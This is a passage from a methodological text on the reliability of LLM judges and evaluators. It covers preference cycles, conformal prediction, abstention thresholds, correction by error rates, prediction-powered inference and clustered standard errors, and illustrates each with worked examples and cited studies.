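An editor can work around B's failures if they are predictable. Suppose B fails on every text longer than ten pages and on no others. The editor can then check the long texts by hand and rely on B for the rest. But if nothing visible distinguishes the texts B fails on, every report carries the same 30% risk of failure, and the editor has to check all of them or accept that risk.

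Most features associated with failure, such as length or language, probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose 40 of 100 texts have such a feature, and 24 of B's 30 failures are among them. The risk of failure is then 60% for a text with the feature and 10% for a text without it. The editor can avoid four fifths of the failures by rechecking those 40 texts.

Such a feature is easy to find by accident in a small test. If a researcher tries 50 unrelated features that each occur in three of B's ten texts, the chance that at least one matches the three failures exactly is about one in three. A feature counts as a warning sign only if it also works on texts that weren't used to find it.

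### Preference cycles

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested two possible warning signs for single documents. One is the preference cycle, in which an evaluator prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A. If the summaries have any true order, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. Detecting a cycle requires no gold annotation.

They used 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Each document had summaries from eight systems. Four older models (from 2024 and early 2025) compared all 28 pairs of summaries per document three times on each criterion. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and each group can contain a cycle. The results for coherence were:

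| Judge | Groups with a cycle | Documents with at least one cycle | Cycles in the worst document | Documents expected to have a cycle if cycles fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 4 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 8 | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 17 | 90% |

On other criteria, up to 67% of documents had a cycle (Llama on fluency). Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low average rates hide widespread inconsistency on individual documents.

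Much of this contrast is arithmetic. A rate of 0.8% over 56 groups gives an average of 0.45 cycles per document. If cycles occurred independently, 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed for Llama. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other judges.

Mistral's cycles were concentrated in half of the documents, and one document had 17, close to the maximum of 20 for eight summaries. Some clustering is unavoidable, though, because reversing just the verdict between the best and worst of eight perfectly ordered summaries creates six cycles.

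A cycle may also be harmless. The judges could answer only "A" or "B", so they had to pick a winner even when two summaries were equally good. Gupta and Kumar compare cycles with their other warning sign by criterion, not document by document, so their comparison doesn't show whether a cycle predicts wrong verdicts.

They also tried to repair the rankings of the eight systems on coherence by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles. Compared with counting wins, this moved one judge's ranking closer to the human ranking, moved another's further away and made no difference for the other two. Each of the two changes came from a single pair of systems swapping places.

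### How to build a conformal prediction set

The other warning sign comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns single scores into ranges with a guaranteed coverage. Here the judges gave each summary a score from 1 to 5. For each judge and criterion, there were 240 summaries, and Gupta and Kumar used a random half of them for calibration. For a coverage of 90%, the steps are:

1. For each of the 120 calibration summaries, calculate the distance between the judge's score and the human score (the average of three ratings, rounded to a whole number).
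2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × 121, rounded up, which is the 109th. This is the threshold.
3. For a new summary, list every score from 1 to 5 that is no further from the judge's score than the threshold. The list is the prediction set.

If the threshold is 1 and the judge gives a score of 4, the set is 3, 4 and 5. The guarantee follows from the same argument as the 1/21 above. The new summary's distance is equally likely to take any of the 121 places in the order, so the probability that it is within the threshold is at least 109/121, or 90.1%.

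Coverage reached 90% for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but the sets were large. They contained an average of 3.0 of the five possible scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, 4.8 for consistency and 4.9 for fluency. A set of all five scores always includes the correct one, so it gives no information about which score is correct.

### Does a wide set mark a hard text?

Gupta and Kumar's main claim is that the width of the set, meaning the number of scores in it, shows how far to trust the judge on a particular text. Over 1,918 scores from all judges and criteria, width had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's actual error. Within single criteria, the correlation was much lower:

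| Criterion | Correlation between width and error |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.16 |
| Fluency | 0.15 |
| Relevance | −0.01 |

They argue that the relationship is real but too noisy to see without pooling. A simpler explanation is that pooling creates most of it. A judge that makes large errors on fluency gets a high threshold for fluency, and therefore wide sets for all summaries. Pooling these with the small errors and narrow sets for relevance produces a strong correlation between width and error, even if width doesn't predict error within either criterion. That correlation doesn't help someone who uses one judge for one criterion.

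The method itself can't tell two texts with the same score apart. Within one split of the data, the threshold is the same for every text, so the width depends only on where the judge's score lies on the scale. With a threshold of 2:

| Judge's score | Prediction set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

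Every summary with a score of 3 gets the widest set, whether it is hard to judge or plainly mediocre. Gupta and Kumar suggest relying on the judge when the set has at most two scores and considering human annotation when it has five. With a threshold of 2, no score would qualify as reliable, and people would recheck exactly the summaries that scored 3. With a threshold of 1, only scores of 1 and 5 would qualify as reliable.

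Width can still correlate with error if the judge is systematically too strict. If people give nearly every summary a 5 for consistency, a judge's score of 5 is usually right and gets a narrow set, while a 3 is usually 2 points too low and gets the widest set. In that case, the rule "distrust any score below 5" would identify errors just as well as width does.

SummEval provides good evidence of such strictness. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to all 1,600 of its summaries. The intervals use the probabilities that the judge assigned to each possible score, so both their position and their width can vary between texts with the same score. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were off by an average of 2.0 points, while the midpoints of its intervals (from a method called R2CCP) were off by only 0.5. But the midpoints' ranking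 of the summaries was only somewhat closer to the human ranking (a correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.22), so most of the improvement came from removing a roughly constant offset.

With the offset gone, the order of the criteria reversed. The intervals averaged 0.7 points wide for consistency and 0.9 for fluency, compared with 2.0 for relevance and 2.6 for coherence. The narrow intervals for fluency don't show that GPT-4o mini judges it well, because almost all the summaries in SummEval are fluent, and predicting the average human rating every time would probably do nearly as well.

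#### Agreement between judges on width

Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tended to assign wide sets to the same documents. The average correlation between two judges' widths was 0.38 for fluency, 0.36 for relevance, 0.32 for consistency and 0.10 for coherence. They take this as proof that width measures the difficulty of the document.

But if width depends only on the score, such agreement just shows that the judges' scores were about equally far from the middle of the scale. Two judges that both give three summaries a 5, a 4 and a 3 will agree perfectly on width, even if human raters gave the same scores as the judges and none of the summaries was hard to score. The judges will also agree on width if one gives a summary a 1 and the other gives it a 5.

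Agreement between judges also doesn't make their scores right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than three people did (an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09). But the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score, which is itself a shaky standard here because the people agreed so little.

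### Coverage of 90% on average

The conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all texts. A method that covers the human score on every easy text but only half of the hard ones still reaches 90% coverage if one text in five is hard (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their sets may be too narrow for hard documents. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) combines the intervals of several judges and recalibrates the result, but the guarantee is still marginal.

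Calibrating separately for each visible group, such as short and long texts, gives 90% coverage within each group. This requires at least nine calibration texts per group, and with only nine, the threshold is the largest distance among them. Calibration does not help with failures that can't be foreseen. B scores 0 on 30% of its texts, and nothing distinguishes those texts from the rest beforehand, so the only valid 90% lower limit for B's F1 is 0 on every text.

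Coverage can also fall below its target in practice. One method that Sheng and colleagues tried reached 73% coverage instead of 90% on a set of about 200 reasoning answers, which they attributed to the small sample. A user should therefore check how often the intervals contain the correct value on annotated texts not used for calibration.

### Other ways to flag doubtful verdicts

One alternative is to run several evaluators and distrust the verdicts they disagree on. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

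Disagreement is therefore a warning sign, but using it takes a lot of work. If people rechecked all 681 disputed items, they would see about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but this would require nine model calls per item and human review of two thirds of the items. The other 29 errors, on which the models agreed, would go unnoticed. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong if the models erred independently. Because they tend to fail on the same items, the nine models provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

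#### Abstaining

An evaluator can also withhold its verdict when it is unsure, but asking the model how confident it is doesn't seem to help. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open models on choosing the better of two answers, and their stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones. A much better method was to show the answers in both orders, average the probabilities the model gave each answer, and treat an even split as uncertainty.

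SCOPE then sets the highest uncertainty threshold at which (errors + 1) / accepted verdicts is at most 10% on a calibration set. The extra error allows for the next, unseen case. The results on two benchmarks were:

| Judge | MT-Bench: errors without abstaining | MT-Bench: verdicts kept at 10% errors | RewardBench: errors without abstaining | RewardBench: verdicts kept at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
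| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27% | 25% | 24% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22% | 50% | 12% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 54% | 13% | 94% |

The judge has to abstain on many comparisons unless it is already close to the target. The method also needs two passes per comparison, access to the model's probabilities and about 1,000 human-labelled comparisons for calibration.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the same team, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, tried to reduce abstentions by having a judge search the web and try again when it was unsure whether an answer was factually correct. With an error limit of 20%, this raised the share of verdicts that Qwen3 8B kept on one set of questions from 7% to 82%. With a limit of 5%, however, the four judges kept at most 2% of their verdicts on Qwen3 8B's answers to another set, HotpotQA, so a person would have had to check nearly all of those answers.

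#### Passing the text on

Doubtful verdicts can go to a stronger model instead of a person, but recent results are discouraging. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two cheap models that return probabilities instead of text. Their confidence was somewhat informative on six of seven rating tasks, where a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one in 57% to 78% of random pairs (guessing would give 50%). It was uninformative on the seventh task, grading essays by language learners.

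Sending the uncertain verdicts to a current language model (such as GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.8 Flash) usually cost less than half as much as having the best such model judge everything. But this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on the rating tasks, about twice as many as if their errors were independent. More expensive models did little better as a second stage.

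People are also an imperfect last resort. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that when raters disagree among themselves, comparing an LLM judge with their pooled label often makes the judge look as good as a person, or better. An error limit of 10% is a limit on disagreement with the gold label, and on contested texts another person might well agree with the model.

None of these abstention methods was built for lists of errors, but a developer could adapt them by counting an F1 below 0.5 as a failure and accepting a report only when the evaluator seems sure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of accepted reports fail, the developer would have to fix the acceptance rule beforehand and then find no failures among at least 29 accepted reports. If the evaluator accepts half of all texts, people would have to annotate about 58. The developer still couldn't use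 that rule to predict which accepted reports would fail.

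## When is the average enough?

Evaluator B's reports are worthless on 30% of texts, which matters to an editor who acts on each report. A developer comparing two summarising systems doesn't act on any single report, but has the evaluator score a few hundred summaries from each system and compares the averages. If the evaluator's failures affect both systems equally, they lower both averages by the same amount, and the better system still has the higher average.

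### How errors cancel

Suppose the quality of a system's summaries varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one system is 0.3 points better than the other on average. The evaluator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points to every score, so its scores have a correlation of only 0.45 with true quality. If everything follows a normal distribution, the better system gets the higher average with these probabilities:

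| Summaries per system | Perfect evaluator | Noisy evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 75% |
| 100 | 98% | 83% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The noisy evaluator needs five times as many summaries to do as well as the perfect one. In general, an evaluator with a correlation of r needs 1/r² times as many.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Characterizing the Confidence of Large Language Model-Based Automatic Evaluation Metrics*. Given hundreds of examples, even metrics that correlated weakly with human judgement could rank systems with high confidence. Their estimates agreed with actual results on RoSE, a summarisation dataset.

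### A later test against human votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Han and Kim had predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but would rank the systems much as the voters did.

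| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Pairs of systems in the voters' order (of 36) | Clear winners not reliably found (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 | 16 |

Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 0 for chance agreement, so the first half of the prediction was right. The second half was right for only two of the judges. (Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results.)

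Averaging can work well. With 25 verdicts per pair of systems, Flash-Lite and Haiku reliably found the voters' winner in 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear gap. It took a sample of 50 or more human votes to do the same for 8 of those pairs.

Part of this success may be luck, though. Compared with the voters, both judges were too generous to systems from Google and OpenAI and too harsh on those from Anthropic. The voters had put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three, so the judges' bias exaggerated existing differences. If the voters had preferred Anthropic's systems, the same bias would have hidden that preference.

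Luna's bias was in the opposite direction. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, it scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did. Collecting more verdicts from Luna would not remove this bias. The votes record only what users liked, so comparing the judges with them doesn't show which judge was right about the quality of the answers.

A second judge is a weak check on such biases. Han and Kim found that Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs of systems where the votes gave a statistically significant winner, including the one pair they both got wrong. Haiku and Luna reached the same significant result on only 8 pairs, and 7 of those were right. Larger panels also share errors, as Kohli's nine judges did. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the gold label on 38 items of one benchmark. Independent errors would have produced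 fewer than one such item, though some of the 38 may simply be hard.

### When errors don't cancel

Systems K and L answer questions, and both are right 60% of the time. The evaluator accepts 10% of the wrong answers from either system. It recognises 90% of the right answers from K but only 70% of those from L, perhaps because L writes longer answers. The shares of answers it accepts are:

K: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

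L: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

K appears to be 12 percentage points better than the other system, although the two are equally good. A larger test makes this wrong conclusion look more certain. The gap is 1.7 standard errors with 100 answers per system, which most researchers would call inconclusive, but 17 standard errors with 10,000.

Variation in accuracy between texts matters even to someone who only looks at averages. An evaluator that does badly on long texts can still compare two systems fairly if both write equally long texts. If one writes longer texts, the comparison is biased against that system.

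In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) found a bias of this kind in XCOMET, a trained metric for translations. XCOMET's scores correlated fairly well (0.65) with human ratings of single Chinese-to-English segments. But a score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best of 15 translation systems and −10.2 for the worst (higher is better).

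To measure the effect on averages, they converted XCOMET's scores to the human scale with one curve for all systems. The converted average was 0.8 points too low for the best system and 2.0 points too high for the worst. Human raters had scored these two systems 4.5 points apart, so the errors removed more than half of the difference. The worst system rose from 15th place to 12th.

Earlier work had similar findings. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (2023) found that a metric's error rates differ between pairs of systems, and *Favi-Score* (2024) found that the strength of a metric's bias varies between systems and affects their ranking.

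When language models are the judges, their bias also depends on how good the judged system is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each judge overrated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. Judges underrated models that were more accurate than themselves.

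### Correcting for known error rates

A researcher who knows the evaluator's error rates can work back to the true share of right answers. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The calculation for K and L above was

accepted share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and solving it for the true share gives

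true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For K, the estimated share of right answers is (0.58 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.60. The numerator subtracts the 10% of answers that the evaluator would accept if all of them were wrong. The denominator is the range of possible accepted shares, from 10% if all answers are wrong to 90% if all are right. For L, the same calculation gives 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60.

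Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In practice, the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers that both people and the evaluator have judged. The confidence interval has to allow for the uncertainty of those estimates too:

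variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here a is the accepted share of n answers, t the estimated true share, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ wrong and m₁ right answers. (The published interval also includes a small adjustment for small samples.)

With 1,000 answers from K and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval is 0.53 to 0.67. Leaving out the two calibration terms would give 0.56 to 0.64, which is too narrow. Even with unlimited answers from K, the interval would be 0.55 to 0.65, because the calibration set would still be small.

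Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1, but the example is unusually favourable. The judge accepts 30% of the answers and has a specificity of 0.7, so the estimated share of correct answers is 0 and the interval can't extend below it. If half of the answers were correct, an interval that narrow would take more than 600 labels with the same judge.

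They also tested the correction on the Chatbot Arena win rates of six older models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

People could instead use the same number of labels on the test answers and ignore the judge. The correction is more precise than this only if the judge is accurate enough. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Lee and colleagues assessed seven judges this way, and none was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

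### What if the error rates come from another system?

The correction still works if the calibration set and the test contain different shares of right answers, but the evaluator's accuracy on right answers has to be the same in both, and so does its accuracy on wrong answers. Suppose a researcher calibrates the evaluator on K's answers, gets 0.9 for both accuracies, and uses them for L. The corrected estimate is 0.36 / 0.8 = 0.45, slightly further from the true 0.60 than the uncorrected 0.46.

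With shared rates, the correction divides the measured difference between two systems by the denominator. The false difference between K and L grows from 0.12 to 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15. With a poor evaluator, the denominator is small, so the false difference grows much more.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large then read their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right answer. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

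| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Prediction-powered inference (explained below) | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. Mistral's sensitivity and specificity for Gemma summed to only 1.09, where 1 would mean its verdicts carried no information. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

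Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's error rates on each model before sharing them. This requires labels for every model, so sharing saves much less labelling. The comparison can also miss a problem. On mathematics questions, it found no clear difference in how well Mistral judged the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 0.089 behind, with an interval that excluded 0, when Gemma was actually 0.003 ahead.

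A judge can also get a raw comparison right without being accurate. On engineering questions, the raw verdicts of another judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the true difference of 0.012 between the two models because it underrated both by about the same amount. Fiedler attributes this to luck.

### Error rates that differ between groups of texts

If the evaluator's error rates depend on something visible, such as length, the researcher can estimate them separately for short and long answers, correct each group and combine the results. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method. This correction would work for K and L if length were the only reason for the difference in sensitivity. But each group needs its own calibration labels, and with few labels the estimated rates are unreliable.

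In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of a small number of human labels. Their method uses the human-labelled texts to find a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. It then looks for the combination of failure rate and error rates that best fits all the human and judge labels, while keeping the error rates within their ranges. A second version groups the texts by the judge's confidence and sets separate ranges for each group.

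In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model answers, the first version's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods without groups. With groups, it was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative, mostly when there were few labels. A 30% lower mean squared error means the typical error is about 16% smaller.

The ranges introduce some bias. If they exclude the true error rates, more data will shrink the random error but not the bias. Shen and colleagues also derive which mistake in estimating the judge's rates distorts the result more. When 5% of answers are failures, a small mistake in the false-positive rate has 19 times the effect of an equal mistake in the share of failures the judge catches, because there are 19 times as many good answers for it to flag wrongly.

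### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity at all. For system L, the steps are:

1. The evaluator judges all 1,000 of L's answers and accepts 46% of them.
2. The researcher draws 100 of these answers at random, and people judge them.
3. On those 100 answers, people accept 60 and the evaluator accepts 46, so the evaluator's average is 0.14 too low.
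4. The researcher adds 0.14 to the evaluator's average for all answers, which gives 0.60.

A real sample would not match the full set this closely, so the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in the 0.14. A refined version, PPI++, also gives the evaluator a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its verdicts follow the human ones. A useless evaluator gets a weight near 0, which makes the result close to the average of the human labels alone.

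The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones. With m labelled answers out of N, the labels are worth about

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

human labels. For L, ρ² is 0.35, so 100 labels are worth about 146. Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, extended the method to search engines, where each query has many documents to judge, and combined 100 human-annotated queries with 10,000 unlabelled examples.

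The labels must come from the system under test. The evaluator's average is only 0.02 too low on K's answers, and adding 0.02 to L's 0.46 would give 0.48. Like the correction by error rates, prediction-powered inference corrects only the average, so it doesn't help an editor who reads a single verdict.

### High agreement can still lead to false findings

Many researchers check a judge against a small human-labelled sample, report that agreement is high and then run significance tests on the raw judge scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice for equally good systems. For several measures of agreement on rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The false positive rate fell to the normal 5% only when agreement was above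 0.99.

A judge with a lot of random error agrees poorly with people, but that error also hides any small bias towards one system. With less random error, agreement rises and the same bias becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk of false positives, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time.

Arawjo also shows how this could happen in a real study. Six language models graded 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and the study used the average of their grades. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the averages agreed well with trained raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66).

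| Grades used to compare the four topics | p-value |
|---|---|
| Raw model grades | 0.00019 |
| Model grades corrected with 30 human-graded essays per topic | 0.31 |
| Human grades for all essays | 0.47 |

The raw grades show a highly significant difference between topics, but the human grades don't support it. The models had graded essays on "Being busy" 0.15 points too high and essays on "Distance learning" 0.06 points too low. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of human-graded essays, only 5% gave a significant result. The topics were chosen because their human grades were nearly equal, so the example shows that such a false finding can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

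A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a second example, with simulated data, a new prompt made a system's texts shorter and 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. The judge gave higher scores to long texts, and its average scores for the two prompts were almost the same (a difference of −0.08 points). With 15 human labels for each version of the prompt, prediction-powered inference estimated the improvement at 1.43 points.

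### Choosing the texts to label

This depends on drawing the labelled texts at random. If annotators pick short texts because they are quicker to read, and the evaluator makes fewer mistakes on those, the correction will be too small. The researcher also can't use the same texts to improve the evaluator's prompt, since the evaluator would then score higher on them than on the rest.

Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per system and considers a judge worth using once ρ² reaches about 0.4. Even then, the gain can be modest. At a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 judge scores per system give about the same precision as 47 human labels alone, so a researcher could do as well without a judge by having people label another 17 texts per system.

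## Does one count the texts or the errors in them?

The 47 human labels in Arawjo's calculation belong to 47 different texts. When people mark errors instead, a single text can supply many labels. Evaluator B's ten texts contain 100 gold errors, of which B found 70. Its recall is 0.70 whether one counts errors or texts, but the standard error depends on the choice:

counting errors: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046

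counting texts: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.145

The second figure is the right one for B. B finds either all ten errors in a text or none, so once someone has checked one error, the other nine add no information. Counting errors gives a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.79 for recall, while counting texts gives 0.42 to 0.98. (B's earlier standard error of 0.15 is slightly larger because it comes from a standard deviation that divides by n − 1.)

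Researchers who build parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, ran into this problem long before language models. *An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar* tested several parsers on 400 sentences with 7,446 words and found that mistakes within a sentence were not independent, so one or two badly parsed sentences could make two parsers look very different. Its significance test swaps the results of whole sentences between parsers, not those of single words.

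### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Most evaluators are less extreme than B. For single hits and misses, the intraclass correlation is:

ρ = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance within texts)

For B, all the variance is between texts, so ρ is 1. For an evaluator that has the same chance of finding any given error in any text, ρ is 0.

The effect on the average follows from the variance of a sum. Suppose a text has m errors, each outcome has a variance of σ², and any two outcomes in the same text have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ² for the single outcomes plus m(m − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the text's recall:

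σ² / m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Without correlation it would be σ²/m, so the last factor shows how much the variance grows. This is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

B's design effect is 1 + 9 × 1 = 10. Its effective sample size is the number of errors divided by the design effect, or 100 / 10 = 10. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so it rises from 0.046 to 0.145.

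Evaluator G was tested on ten texts with five gold errors each. The real variance between texts was 0.059. The variance within texts was 0.16 (the chance variance of 0.032 times the five errors per text), so ρ is 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.16) = 0.27. The design effect is therefore 2.1, and the 50 gold errors give about as much information as 24 independent ones.

More errors per text would help G only a little. At the same ρ, a text with ten errors gives as much information as 2.9 independent errors, and a text with 40 gives as much as 3.5. However long the text is, this equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.7.

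A small correlation can also make intervals much too narrow when groups are large. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated a classifier with a true score of 0.90 on texts by 5 to 50 people, who had each written about 30. The correlation between texts by the same person was only about 0.11, but with 30 texts per person the design effect was about 4. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score about 65% of the time instead of 95%.

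### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a method from the social sciences to language model evaluation that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It assumes that the groups are a random sample from a larger population, but allows any pattern of correlation within them. For recall, Miller's formula is equivalent to these steps:

1. For each text, multiply the overall recall by the number of gold errors. This is the number of errors one would expect the evaluator to find.
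2. Subtract it from the number the evaluator actually found.
3. Square the differences, add them up, take the square root and divide by the number of gold errors in all texts.

B found 3 more errors than expected on each of seven texts and 7 fewer on each of the other three. The squared differences therefore sum to 7 × 9 + 3 × 49 = 210, and the clustered standard error is √210 / 100 = 0.145. If the misses had been scattered at random, many of the differences would have been close to 0.

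Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in several languages.

| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |

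MGSM has 250 groups of ten questions. Squaring the ratio of 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 700 independent ones.

The method also works for pooled F1. One replaces the differences in step 2 with 2TP − F1 × (2TP + FP + FN) for each text, where F1 is the pooled score, and divides by the sum of 2TP + FP + FN over all texts. For B this again gives 0.145.

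#### Too few texts, or one that dominates

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. A common correction, which Miller's formula omits, multiplies the variance by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of groups. This raises B's standard error from 0.145 to 0.153. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) also describe the usual practice of replacing the 1.96 in the interval with a larger value from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom (2.26 for ten groups). They warn that the interval is often still too narrow.

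MacKinnon and colleagues say there is "no magic number" of groups above which the method becomes reliable. Twenty can be enough if the groups are similar, but even 200 can be too few if they aren't. The method is least reliable when one group is very large. In a simulation where one group held half the data, tests that should have given a false positive 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time, even with 201 groups.

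A long text can have the same effect on pooled F1. In the earlier example of one report with 40 gold errors and four notes with 2 each, the report accounts for four fifths of the sum of squares behind the standard error. The standard error of 0.06 looks precise, but it gives little information about how the evaluator would do on another long report.

Many positive cases can also come from only a few groups. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* tested a medical prediction model on sequences of blood tests, with several sequences from each patient. For one category of blood disorders, the 21 positive sequences came from only four patients. The model scored 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers resampled whole patients, the 95% interval was 0.43 to 0.99.

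Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested Miller's method on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 grouped questions. The method's intervals contained the true score too rarely when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals with the right coverage at every benchmark size, but the simulated data followed that model's assumptions.

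### A hundred problems from ten templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping on real model results. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and creates variants by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems, then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems each for every combination of templates and variants:

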